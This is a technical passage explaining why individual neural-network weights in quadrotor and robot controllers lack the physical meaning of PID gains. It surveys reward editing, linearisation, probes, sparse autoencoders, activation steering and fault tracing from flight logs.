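A ReLU network with the layer sizes of the PX4 network (15 inputs, 64 and 32 hidden units, four outputs) has 60 local gains in each region, one from every input to every motor. Each gain is a sum of up to 64 × 32 = 2,048 products of three weights. If an engineer changes one weight between the two hidden layers, all 60 gains will generally change wherever both units it connects are active. The change also moves the boundary at which the second unit switches on. To change only one of the 60 gains, the engineer would have to adjust many weights together, and this would also change the gains in neighbouring regions.

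Cohan and colleagues noted the resemblance to gain scheduling and counted the regions in trained policies. They trained networks of 18 sizes on each of four simulated walking, running and swimming robots. The number of regions that a path crossed was roughly proportional to the number of units. Earlier work on image classifiers had similarly found about one crossing per unit along a straight line. At that rate, a line through the input space of the PX4-sized network would cross nearly a hundred boundaries.

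The researchers had expected training to concentrate the network's regions in the states the robot visits most, since smaller regions allow finer control. But the density of regions along the final policy's path rose by only about 50% during training and ended in the same range as the density along paths of random actions. These robots are not quadrotors, but the result gives little reason to expect a network's regions to correspond to flight conditions such as hovering or fast climbing, the way a gain schedule's regions do.

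The network of Kunapuli and colleagues uses ELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, so it has no sharp boundaries between regions. The formula still holds if ELU's slopes replace the ones and zeros in D₁ and D₂, and the local gains then vary continuously with the state.

### Many sets of weights for one controller

A single weight also has no fixed value, because different sets of weights can produce exactly the same commands. The first term of the two-unit example, 2·ReLU(e + 1), equals 1·ReLU(2e + 2) and 4·ReLU(0.5e + 0.5). The weight outside the ReLU is 2, 1 or 4 depending on the version, but the drone flies identically.

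*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the two general rules for changing a hidden layer's parameters without changing the network's output. An engineer can reorder the layer's units, provided that each unit's incoming weights, offset and outgoing weights move together. An engineer can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and offset by any positive number α and divide its outgoing weights by α. Reordering works with any activation function. Rescaling works only if multiplying the activation function's input by α also multiplies its output by α, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes. ReLU meets this condition, but sigmoid, tanh and ELU do not.

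The units in the PX4-sized network can be ordered in 64!·32! ways, about 3 × 10¹²⁴, and rescaling adds 96 freely chosen factors. Rescaling makes the size of an edit ambiguous. Adding 0.1 to the outgoing weight in 2·ReLU(e + 1) raises the command at zero error by 0.1 m/s, while the same addition in the equivalent 1·ReLU(2e + 2) raises it by 0.2 m/s. Percentage changes to a weight avoid this problem, just as they gave a fairer measure of fragility for the magnetic-suspension controller.

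Symmetry matters most after retraining, because notes about unit 17 in the old network do not apply to unit 17 in the new one. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes networks that start from different random weights, train on the same data and end up with very different weights that compute similar functions. Recent work suggests that the weights of such networks may be close once researchers match up their units, and under certain conditions reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries. An engineer could then make the weights unique by sorting the units and scaling each unit's incoming weight vector to length one, but this would not give the weights a physical meaning.

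### What a training step changes elsewhere

In practice, a training program changes all the weights together. At each step, it takes a batch of states and moves every weight in proportion to its influence on the outputs in those states.

In the two-unit example, let the program adjust only the first weight, the second weight and the final offset. Their influences on the command are ReLU(e + 1), ReLU(e − 1) and 1, which at two metres equal 3, 1 and 1. A step that lowers the command there by 0.5 changes the three numbers by −0.5/11 times this list, where 11 = 3² + 1² + 1². At any other error e′, the command changes by

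−0.5 × [3·ReLU(e′ + 1) + 1·ReLU(e′ − 1) + 1] / 11

The bracket measures the overlap between the two lists of influences. On target, the overlap is 4, so the step creates a false command of −0.18 m/s. At four metres, the overlap is 19 and the command falls by 0.86 m/s. This is more than it falls at two metres, the only distance at which the step was meant to change it.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give the same relation for networks of any size. If s is a state in the batch and s̄ is one outside it, then for a small step

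change in π(s̄) ≈ ∇π(s̄)ᵀ∇π(s) × push at s

where ∇π lists the influence of every weight on the output, and the push is the direction in which the training program wants to move the command at s. They call such unintended changes *churn*. *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a related formula for one training algorithm, so an engineer can in principle calculate what a small update will do in a chosen state before making it.

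*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reported that in a typical run of DQN, an algorithm that learned Atari video games by scoring every possible action, a single update changed the highest-scoring action in about 10% of all states. This percentage does not apply to motor commands, because a tiny change in scores can change which of two nearly equal actions ranks highest, while a tiny change in a motor command remains tiny.

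Overlap is also useful because it lets a policy trained on simulated flights handle states it never visited. A controller that stored a separate command for every state would have no interference, but it could not generalise. Tang and Berseth reduced churn by penalising changes to the outputs on a second batch of states, which also improved learning on several simulated robots. Their analysis also covers PPO, in which churn can push the policy beyond the algorithm's limit on each update.

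### Feedback changes which states come next

So far the comparison has concerned commands in given states. In flight, each command also affects the next state, so a small error can accumulate. Suppose that an edit adds a constant error ε to every step, and that the closed loop multiplies any existing deviation by a factor a:

x_next = a·x + ε

The deviation levels off at 10ε when a = 0.9 but exceeds 1,000ε after 50 steps when a = 1.1. The effect of an edit therefore depends on the closed loop as well as on the edit itself.

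In *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022) took a trained policy for a simulated walking humanoid, varied one network weight by up to 1 in either direction and recorded the total loss over 1,000 steps. The curve was jagged, with sudden jumps. Some of the jumps arise because a fall ended the simulation early, so a slight change to the network weight that made the humanoid fall altered the score for all the remaining steps. A hovering quadrotor should have a smoother curve because it touches nothing.

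In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to imitate an expert policy for a simulated two-legged walker. They had plenty of data, and neither the expert nor the physics involved any randomness. As training progressed, the imitator's error on single actions fell smoothly, but its total reward over 1,000 steps swung sharply, sometimes from one update to the next. When they moved a good imitator's weights by small amounts in two directions, the error on single actions again changed smoothly, while the reward varied erratically. A running average of the weights over recent updates removed most of the swings during training.

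An engineer who compares an old and a new network on recorded states is also checking single actions, so the two networks can agree closely on every recorded state and still fly differently.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that an imitator's errors can compound even when the plant is stable. In the problems they constructed, disturbances die out quickly both when the plant runs by itself and when the expert controls it. Yet any smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors in operation that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens because the same data fit two different plants, and no single policy can copy the expert while keeping both stable. In a simulation of such a plant, sending no command gave larger errors at first but ended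 up better than every learned policy.

These are worst cases for a learner that is not given the plant's dynamics and cannot try out actions on the plant. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain imitation works well if the expert's data are spread widely enough. Reinforcement learning in a simulator exposes the policy to the consequences of its own mistakes.

Changing a classical gain also changes which states the drone visits. The formulas for natural frequency and damping include this effect because they are derived from an equation that describes the controller and the aircraft together. No comparable formula connects a network weight to the aircraft's motion.

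### Editing the reward instead

Since engineers cannot usefully edit the weights, they edit the reward or the simulator and train again. This can take little computing. Kunapuli and colleagues, for example, ran 200 million simulated steps of training in about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

Kunapuli and colleagues also solved a specific problem by editing their reward for position, which is proportional to exp(−d/δ), where d is the distance from the target and δ is a tolerance. With δ = 0.8 m, a drone two metres away receives 8% of the maximum and one 10 cm away receives 88%, so the drone has a clear incentive to approach but gains little from closing the last few centimetres. With δ = 0.1 m, a drone 10 cm away receives only 37%, but one two metres away receives practically nothing and so gets no useful guidance. They therefore started at 0.8 m and halved the tolerance every 50 million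 steps until it reached 0.1 m. They found this essential for agile flight without a large lasting error.

Changing a reward term can have a recognisable effect, much as changing a gain does. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training quadrotor policies with one reward term removed at a time. Without the penalty on jerk (the rate of change of acceleration), the policy produced small, fast oscillations. *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?* (2024) sets the trade-off between smoothness and agility with one coefficient, λ, which multiplies a smoothness reward based on the difference between successive commands. A larger λ favours smoother commands but can prevent the sharp manoeuvres that a difficult course requires.

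An engineer can make rough predictions from a reward. Saj and colleagues penalise squared distance with a coefficient of 30 and squared velocity with a coefficient of 3. If only these two terms mattered and the drone could change velocity instantly, the best policy would fly towards the target at √(30/3) ≈ 3.2 m/s for each metre of distance. Doubling the velocity penalty would reduce this to about 2.2 m/s. But the calculation ignores the reward's other terms, the drone's inertia and the possibility that training falls short of the best policy. Saj and colleagues chose their coefficients empirically.

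The shortfall can be large. Cohan and colleagues trained a simulated running robot with the same reward and amount of training each time, but the final scores ranged from 2,576 to 5,036 across network sizes and random starting points.

The velocity penalty also applies to every approach, so raising it to fix an overshoot after fast runs would slow the drone on all of them. The engineer could restrict the penalty to fast stops, but training would still change weights that other behaviours share.

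Moving to real hardware means adjusting the coefficients again. In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) say that engineers usually tune the coefficients for animated characters and robots by trial and error, with a new training run for each change. They add that smoothness terms typically need much larger coefficients on a real robot than on a simulated one. To avoid the repeated runs, they trained a policy that takes the coefficients as additional inputs, so users can change them after training.

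Sometimes engineers need to change the simulator to correct a policy's behaviour. When Kunapuli and colleagues trained a policy without motor lag or thrust limits, it performed badly once they added them. A policy trained with both in the simulator did not have this problem. The engineers supplied the missing physics, but training determined which of the policy's 138,244 parameters changed.

### A PID controller is also a network

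The two-unit example shows that changing a weight can have side effects even in a small network. But writing a controller as a neural network does not by itself make its numbers hard to interpret, as the PID controller shows. In *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026) set out the proof that a PID controller can be written this way, which they present as a classical fact rather than their own discovery.

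On a computer, a PID controller with a sampling period Δ replaces the integral by a running sum and the derivative by a difference:

I_t = I_{t−1} + Δ·e_t

u_t = Kp·e_t + Ki·I_t + Kd·(e_t − e_{t−1})/Δ

Now take a recurrent network that carries two numbers from one step to the next, the running sum and the last error. The rule for updating them is fixed. Three trainable weights produce the output:

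u_t = c₁·I_{t−1} + c₂·e_{t−1} + c₀·e_t

Substituting the running sum into the PID law and collecting terms gives

c₁ = Ki, c₂ = −Kd/Δ and c₀ = Kp + Δ·Ki + Kd/Δ

With these weights the network and the PID controller produce the same command for every sequence of errors. Solving the equations for the gains gives Ki = c₁, Kd = −Δ·c₂ and Kp = c₀ − Δ·c₁ + c₂, so every set of three weights corresponds to exactly one set of three gains.

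The weights as a set correspond to the PID gains, but a single weight can affect two gains. With Kp = 2, Ki = 1, Kd = 0.1 and Δ = 0.01 s, the weights are c₁ = 1, c₂ = −10 and c₀ = 12.01. Changing c₂ from −10 to −11 raises the derivative gain by 10%, to 0.11, but also halves the proportional gain, to 1. An engineer who wanted slightly more damping would get a much weaker controller. If the final layer instead receives the present error, its sum and its rate of change, each weight is a gain and the problem disappears. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues trained the PID part in this form, partly because gradient descent on c₀, c₁ and c₂ becomes very slow when the sampling period is short.

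In many recurrent networks, including the widely used LSTM, every hidden value stays between −1 and 1, so the output is limited. If the error stays at 1, the integral term grows without limit, and no such network can follow it indefinitely. Real motors also have limited output, and an LSTM can learn to approximate the integral over the flight times in its training, but no single weight in it is the integral gain.

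Engineers can also give an ordinary feedforward network known gains in one region of states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Quadratic Regulator Regions* (2020) adjusts the weights directly so that the policy in that region equals a linear quadratic regulator, the classical optimal controller for a linear model and quadratic penalties. An engineer can then state the gains in that region and analyse them with standard methods, but the individual weights are no easier to interpret.

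Adding a single term to a PID controller can change the best values for its existing gains. In an example from Félix-Arredondo and colleagues, the best command for a nonlinear plant, judged one step ahead, includes ½·e − (6/55)·e², along with integral and derivative terms. A network with a weight for each term learns a weight of 0.5 on e. Without the e² term, and with errors scattered around 0.5, the best proportional gain would be 0.358. The gain is lower because, over that range of errors, e² partly acts as a proportional term, equivalent on average to 1.3·e, and 0.5 − (6/55)·1.3 = 0.358. An engineer who removed the squared term would therefore also need to change the weight on e to get the best PID controller.

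Félix-Arredondo and colleagues restore the meaning by subtracting the part of the extra term that the PID terms can predict. The weight on e is then 0.358, which remains the best proportional gain when the extra term is off, although its value still depends on which errors the designer expects. In the network of Kunapuli and colleagues, each first-layer unit responds to a mixture of all 21 inputs, and ordinary training does nothing to remove the overlaps among the 256 units.

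## What can be read out of a trained controller?

An engineer can compute meaningful quantities from a trained network as a whole, although a single weight has no physical meaning. The methods range from differentiating the policy at one point to searching its internal signals for concepts such as grasping. All of them examine the network that runs on the machine, whereas distillation trains a readable tree or formula to imitate that network.

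### Local gains at one operating point

To *linearise* a policy, an engineer chooses an operating point, such as a steady hover, and calculates how much each command changes when each input changes slightly:

u ≈ u₀ + K·(x − x₀)

Here x₀ is the list of inputs at the operating point, u₀ is the list of commands at that point, and K is the table of local gains. Software for training networks can compute K automatically.

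In an end-to-end quadrotor policy, each row of K belongs to one motor. By adding and subtracting rows, the engineer can convert them into gains for total thrust and for roll, pitch and yaw torque. A policy without memory can then be set beside a cascade whose four loops are all proportional. Suppose the engineer divides the roll torque by the inertia and finds these local gains at hover:

| Input | Angular acceleration per unit of error | Equivalent cascade gain (per second) |
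|---|---|---|
| Roll rate | 15 per rad/s | Rate: kr = 15 |
| Roll angle | 150 per rad | Attitude: ka = 150/15 = 10 |
| Sideways velocity | 30 per m/s | Velocity: 9.8 × 30/150 = 1.96 |
| Sideways position | 15 per m | Position: 15/30 = 0.5 |

The 9.8 is the acceleration due to gravity, which relates a small tilt to sideways acceleration. The formulas for the two-gain cascade give a natural frequency in roll of √150 = 12.2 rad/s and a damping ratio of ½·√(15/10) = 0.61, so the drone overshoots a small change of tilt by about 9%. The same damping formula gives 0.99 for the position response, so the drone should approach a nearby target with almost no overshoot.

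The engineer can also use the commands u₀ to calculate where the drone will settle. If the thrust at the target height accelerates the drone upwards at 0.2 m/s², and the local gain on height is 8 m/s² per metre, the drone settles 2.5 cm too high. The engineer can look for gains that make no physical sense as well. On a symmetrical quadrotor, the roll and pitch gains should be nearly equal, and a yaw rate should produce hardly any roll torque at hover.

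These predictions hold only near the operating point. The two-unit height controller from the previous section has a local gain of 2 at zero error, which predicts a climb of 4 m/s when the drone is two metres too low, but the controller commands 2.5 m/s. An engineer can linearise again at other speeds and tilts, but the resulting table doesn't describe how the controller behaves between those points.

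Memory makes a linearised policy harder to interpret. RAPTOR, the small recurrent policy that flies many different quadrotors, has 22 inputs, four outputs and 16 hidden numbers that it carries from one step to the next. Its linearised form needs 760 coefficients to relate 38 incoming numbers to 20 outgoing ones. Like the coefficients of a compressed LQG controller, those that involve the hidden numbers have no obvious units. The engineer can still plot how strongly the linearised policy responds to each input at each frequency, because this does not depend on how the network represents its memory. But the hidden numbers may settle at different values on different aircraft, in which case the local gains may also differ.

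For a robot that works from camera images, K would contain a gain for every pixel, so researchers look at the signals inside the network instead.

### Linear probes

A *linear probe* estimates a known quantity from a network's internal signals. The engineer records the signals in many situations in which the quantity is known, and fits the formula

estimate = w·h + b

where h is the list of signals, w a list of coefficients and b an offset. The network itself stays unchanged.

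Eschmann and colleagues used a probe to test whether RAPTOR's hidden numbers contain information about the aircraft. RAPTOR receives no description of the quadrotor it is flying and was never trained to produce one, so any information must come from how the aircraft has responded so far. The researchers flew 100 new episodes with each of the 1,000 simulated quadrotors from RAPTOR's training, starting from random states. They fitted the probe to 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%.

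The probe recovered the thrust-to-weight ratio with a mean squared error of 0.047 and an R² of 0.949, accounting for about 95% of the variation. These figures imply a typical error of about 0.22, while the ratio itself has a standard deviation of about 0.96. For comparison, the ratio is about 1.75 for the Crazyflie and about 3.2 for the x500, a much larger quadrotor. In one simulated recovery, the drone started two metres off target in both horizontal directions and pitched back by 90°. The probe's estimate quickly reached the right range and kept improving.

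The probe was tested on new flights by quadrotors from the same thousand, so the result does not show how accurate it would be on other aircraft.

A probe can also succeed when the controller doesn't use the quantity. For example, suppose a policy has two internal signals, h₁ and h₂, and its command is 3h₁. If h₂ tracks the battery voltage, a probe can recover the voltage perfectly, even though h₂ has no effect on the command. Correlations can also mislead. If every heavy drone in the simulator also had slow motors, a probe for motor delay would succeed on a network that responds only to weight.

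RAPTOR must respond to something related to the thrust-to-weight ratio, because the correct motor commands depend on it. But a good probe does not prove that RAPTOR uses the combination w·h to set those commands. To test this, an engineer could shift the hidden numbers h along w in simulation and check whether the thrust changes as it should for a heavier aircraft.

Experiments on robot arms show that a controller can make little use of information that can be read out of it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot motion. In the late layers of each model, a probe identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy. Yet how much one model, OpenVLA-OFT, used the prompt depended on the scene. In one set of simulated tasks, it completed 96% with an empty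 prompt and 100% with the correct one. In another set, where the scene did not reveal which task to do, an empty prompt reduced its success from 98% to 12%. When another model, π0.5, was instructed not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make the same distinction in control-theory terms. They call a property observable at a layer if a probe can read it there, and controllable if changing the layer's signals can bring it into a chosen range. Their probes recovered the position of the robot's hand with an R² between 0.81 and 1.00 across four models, but recovered the motion commands less accurately. Some of the models receive measurements of the arm as inputs, so part of the probes' success may come from those inputs.

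### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only quantities that somebody has thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* searches for patterns without labels. It is a second network that re-expresses the first network's signals as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the signals from that list:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc·x))

x̂ = W_dec·z

Here x is the list of signals, z the list of features and x̂ the reconstruction. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts both grids of weights to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Researchers then look at what the robot was doing when each feature was active and try to name the feature.

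Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, applied this method to π0.5, which has a large backbone that processes images and text and a smaller *action expert* that generates the motion. In the backbone, each autoencoder turned 2,048 signals into 2,048 features, of which at most 100 were active at once. Larger feature sets contained many more features that never became active.

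Thousands of features are too many to inspect by hand, so Swann and colleagues measured how many recorded episodes activated each feature, how often it switched on within an episode and how long it stayed on. A general feature for grasping switches on briefly at grasps in many scenes, while a memorised feature tends to stay on throughout one episode or a few similar ones. The researchers labelled a random sample of features by hand and trained a simple classifier to sort the rest.

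The large majority of features corresponded to memorised sequences from particular training demonstrations. The boundary between memorised and general features was not sharp. One feature was most active when the robot grasped chess pieces in a certain office, but it also responded weakly to chess boards elsewhere. Fine-tuning on small datasets increased memorisation, while larger and more varied datasets produced more general features. An engineer could treat a high proportion of memorised features as a warning that a policy may fail when the scene changes.

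A feature's name can be plausible but wrong, because an object and its usual location often go together in training data. A feature that seems to represent a cup may represent the place where the cup stood. Grant and colleagues tested this by recording π0.5's internal signals during one task and inserting them into the action expert during another. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the robot's motion resembled the recorded task more than the current one. They repeated the test on a real arm after moving the recorded object by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position, even when nothing was there. At least in the layers they replaced, the signals encoded a place in the workspace rather than the object.

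An autoencoder can also omit details that the controller needs. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* by running robots on the reconstructed signals. In a middle layer of the OpenVLA model, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA builds each action from seven choices among 256 levels, so a small error can select the wrong level, and feedback can then amplify the mistake. In the same test on π0.5, which outputs continuous motions, the success rate was at least 95% at every layer. Engineers therefore have to test an autoencoder in the closed loop before relying on its features.

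Jin and colleagues also objected to naming features by watching videos, because a feature that is active during a grasp need not cause it. They located key moments from the motion of the robot's hand, grouped them into recurring events such as grasping and releasing, and ranked features by how their activity changed around these events. They set the top-ranked features to zero, one at a time. In OpenVLA, this reduced the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while removing randomly chosen features had almost no effect. In π0.5's backbone, no ranking produced an average drop of more than 2.8 percentage points. In its action expert, removing one top-ranked feature usually made the robot fail every time, whether features were ranked by events or by average activity. These failures show that the feature is important but reveal little about what it does.

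Some quantities also do not fit into a single feature, such as the position of a robot's hand, which has three coordinates. An ordinary autoencoder may split the possible positions among several features, each covering a small region. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes an autoencoder whose features are blocks of several numbers, often three. The overall magnitude of the numbers in a block indicates how strongly the feature is present, and their individual values can indicate, for example, where the hand is.

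### Steering a running network

To *steer* a network, an engineer changes its internal signals while it runs. In the simplest version, the software adds a fixed direction v to the signals at every step, multiplied by a strength α:

h_new = h + α·v

*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* describes how to use a model's vocabulary to choose which units to change. Each unit in certain layers adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's signals. The researchers listed the words most closely associated with each vector, picked groups of units associated with "fast" or "slow", and held those units at a constant value. In simulation, they tried groups of 10 and 20 units at six strengths, on ten tasks with ten runs each. The robot's hand moved 28% farther on average with the fast groups than with the slow ones. But the standardised effect ranged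 from −0.09 to 1.42, so some settings had almost no effect or a slightly reversed one.

The researchers also fine-tuned a model for a real robot arm on 75 demonstrations in which the arm carried a toy at a low, medium or high level. The instructions never mentioned height. Activating six units associated with "low" lowered the arm's path, but activating six associated with "high" made little difference. Similarly, activating units associated with "slow" reduced the commanded speed, but activating those associated with "fast" did not increase it. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the commands the model produced without these activations, while the researchers recorded what it would have commanded with them. The test therefore did not show how the arm would have moved if the altered commands had affected what the cameras saw next.

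Jin and colleagues changed a robot's behaviour by scaling one feature at a time. Multiplying one feature in π0.5's action expert by 1.5 made a simulated robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher in one task, and multiplying another raised the lift by 7.2 cm in a second task. The robot completed all 50 trials. This is close to the adjustable height parameter an engineer would want. But the researchers had picked the first feature at random for comparison, rather than by interpreting it. When they reduced features in the action expert towards zero, performance fell from nearly normal to complete failure over a narrow range of strengths. On a real robot, they restricted the range of strengths because a poorly chosen one could cause large, dangerous motions.

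Buurmeijer and colleagues used a probe to decide how much to steer. If the probe's estimate exceeds an upper limit, the software shifts the signals by the smallest amount that brings the estimate back to the limit:

change in h = (limit − estimate)·w / ‖w‖²

If the estimate is within the allowed range, nothing changes. The formula guarantees the probe's estimate, but not the robot's motion. Closed-loop tests on π0.5 compared the method with changes to the written prompt and with the vocabulary method, which selects units by their associated words:

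| Desired behaviour | No steering | Changed prompt | Vocabulary method | Probe-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The wine-bottle figures come from 100 runs per method and the others from 50 runs on a real robot. The vocabulary method made the bottle grasp much worse. Probe-based steering helped in every case, but about a quarter of the grasps were still wrong.

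Blocks of features also gave better control over which object a robot chose. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* reports 60 closed-loop trials in which researchers told a robot to put one object in a basket and steered it towards another. The robot put the other object in the basket in 93.3% of trials with block features, compared with 75.0% with ordinary autoencoder features. The researchers also changed where the model located an object, but tested those changes only on the model's first predicted motions. Using them throughout a task would require tracking objects as they move through the image.

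Steering can also make a policy more reliable without selecting a named behaviour. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded up to ten successful and ten failed runs of each task and trained linear classifiers to tell them apart. Steering along the classifiers' directions raised π0.5's average success rate from 44.4% to 66.2% on 15 simulated tasks with altered scenes or layouts.

Given one moment from a success and one from a failure, the classifiers ranked the two correctly 88% of the time on average. Yet Lei and colleagues could not tell from a classifier whether to steer along its direction or against it. As they increased the steering strength, success rose in some tasks, fell in others, and rose and then fell in others. They had to find the right strength by trying five values, with 20 runs each, and to try the opposite direction when success kept falling. Following this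 procedure would take an engineer at least 100 trial runs for each new task.

### Is steering a form of editing?

In the simplest case, steering has the same effect as editing the stored weights, even though it leaves them unchanged. If a layer computes W·x + b, adding α·v to its output has the same effect as replacing the offset b with b + α·v. Holding a unit at a constant value has the same effect as setting its incoming weights to zero and choosing a suitable offset. The advantage of steering is that an engineer can switch it off and get the original controller back.

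This equivalence also explains some of the side effects. A constant steering direction acts in every situation, even where the engineer wanted no change, just like the changed offset that left the two-unit controller's drone too low. Jin and colleagues found that removing a feature chosen for certain tasks reduced success on those tasks and on others by nearly the same amount.

Conditional steering can be more local. The upper limit used by Buurmeijer and colleagues works like an extra ReLU unit that switches on only when the probe's estimate is too high. How well it confines the change depends on the probe, which may be inaccurate in situations unlike those in its training data. Das and colleagues also steer a quadrotor conditionally, but they use a trained steering policy, so the engineer has no single number to adjust.

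Features can also guide retraining. In the work that introduced block features, one feature was active when a robot recovered from a failed grasp. The researchers used it to find recovery episodes in the training data, then retrained π0.5 so that it did not learn from the recovery motions, which made up 1.38% of the total. To test this, they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp. The original model took 3.1 seconds on average to reopen it, and the retrained model took 12.9 seconds. Success at ordinary pick-and-place tasks did not fall. The edit changed the chosen behaviour and preserved at least one other, but it required a new training run.

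### A steering strength compared with a gain

The attitude gain ka from the two-gain cascade is a useful standard for judging how adjustable a steered network is.

| | Attitude gain | Steering strength |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Target rotation rate per unit of angle error | Size of a change to internal signals, usually without a physical unit |
| Usable range | Engineers can estimate it from the rate loop and the motor lag | Engineers find it by trial, and success may collapse within a narrow band |
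| Predictability | Engineers can calculate the new speed and damping in advance | The size of the effect, and sometimes its sign, is unknown before testing |
| Side effects | Leaves the rate loop's own response unchanged but affects the loops outside | Can affect unrelated tasks as much as the intended one |

The comparison favours the gain partly because its job is simpler. No gain in a classical cascade determines whether a robot picks up a mug by the handle. To get that behaviour from a conventional system, an engineer would have to program the perception and grasp planning separately. Steering is most useful for behaviours like this, which people can name but cannot easily express as a formula.

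For a physical quantity, a conventional limit on the commanded motion may be enough. Buurmeijer and colleagues also required the robot to keep its lift below 10 cm in one test and above 20 cm in another. Probe-based steering met these limits much more often than the unmodified policy did. The vocabulary method met the upper limit in about 74% of runs and never met the lower one. Directly restricting the commanded motion also worked well, and it needed only a 4 cm margin for the lower limit so that the correction began early enough.

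## How are faults traced and hardware changes handled?

An engineer investigating a fault usually starts from a flight log. Suppose the log shows a hovering quadrotor rising and sinking every second or two, even though its target height is constant.

### A slow vertical oscillation

In a cascade, the engineer can plot target against response for each of the two loops that control height. The position loop sets a target climb rate, and the velocity loop sets the thrust.

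| What the log shows | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| The climb rate follows its target closely, but both swing | Position gain too high, or a faulty height estimate | Lower the position gain and hover again |
| The climb rate lags behind its target, then overshoots | Velocity loop, often too much integral gain | Lower the integral gain |
| The acceleration is weaker or later than the thrust command implies | Motors, propellers or battery | Measure the thrust on a stand |
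| The estimated climb rate lags behind the accelerometer | State estimate | Measure the delay |

The comparison narrows the search to one loop with at most three gains, or to a part outside the controller.

The engineer can also rule out some causes by calculation. If the velocity measurement arrives d seconds late and the motors respond at once, the height error e obeys

e″(t) + kv·e′(t − d) + kv·kp·e(t) = 0

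where kp is the position gain and kv the velocity gain. With kp = 1 and kv = 5 per second, the oscillation never dies out once d reaches 0.27 s. A motor lag of 50 ms lowers that limit only to 0.22 s. A delay of 20 ms therefore cannot explain the symptom in this cascade.

Eschmann and colleagues saw a similar slow vertical oscillation when RAPTOR, their recurrent end-to-end policy, flew some of their quadrotors. RAPTOR has no target climb rate for an engineer to plot. However, PX4 can log RAPTOR's inputs and motor commands, and the policy's 16 hidden numbers start from zero at each activation, so an engineer can replay the logged inputs and recompute every command. A mismatch with the logged commands would point to a software fault, while a match would show that the network ran correctly but not why the drone oscillated.

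Eschmann and colleagues compared the aircraft and found that the oscillation appeared only on quadrotors without an extended Kalman filter, a program that combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of position, velocity and orientation. These quadrotors used a simpler filter to estimate orientation and took velocity directly from a motion-capture system, which tracks the drone with cameras. The researchers suspected a communication delay. When they delayed the velocity input by 10 to 30 ms in simulation, quadrotors with different dynamics began to oscillate in the same way.

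They think RAPTOR is sensitive to such short delays because it uses changes in velocity to estimate how strongly the aircraft responds to its commands. If the velocity data arrives late, the policy may at first underestimate a powerful drone's response and command too much thrust. The gains of an ordinary cascaded controller don't depend on this kind of estimate.

To reduce the oscillation, the researchers added a short-term velocity estimate from the accelerometer to the delayed measurement. At each step of length Δt, the software computes

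v_a,new = e^(−Δt/T)·v_a,old + a·Δt

where a is the measured acceleration with gravity removed and T sets how quickly old readings fade. During a steady acceleration, a measurement delayed by d is too low by a·d, while v_a settles at about a·T. Setting T equal to the delay would therefore cancel the error. The fading also limits the effect of sensor bias: with T = 20 ms, a constant accelerometer error of 0.1 m/s² adds only 2 mm/s.

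This correction substantially reduced the oscillations without changing any weights. The simulation had shown that a delay could cause the fault, and the correction's success makes it likely that a delay did. The researchers also suggest training with noisier velocity inputs, accelerometer readings and simulated delays, but each would require a new training run.

### A steady offset

Suppose the drone hovers steadily but too low after someone attaches a payload weighing 10% as much as the drone. With a cascaded controller, the engineer checks that the velocity loop has an integral term and, if the height recovers too slowly, raises the integral gain. The integral term settles at the extra thrust needed to carry the payload, here 10% of the original hover thrust, so the engineer can also read the added weight from the log.

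A memoryless policy with a local height gain of 8 m/s² per metre would hover 12 cm too low with this payload, because only an error that large produces the extra thrust. Engineers can retrain it with a reward that gives more weight to small errors, as Kunapuli and colleagues did by tightening their tolerance. The shape of the reward affects how much the policy gains by reducing a small error. With the squared penalty used by Saj and colleagues, moving from 2 cm to 1 cm off target gains 0.009 points out of a maximum of 4 per step. The reward for training RAPTOR subtracts the distance itself, so the same improvement gains 0.01 points out of a maximum of 1.5.

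Engineers can also change the simulator. For example, Gräfe and colleagues greatly reduced the hover error in their tests by varying the simulated aircraft during training.

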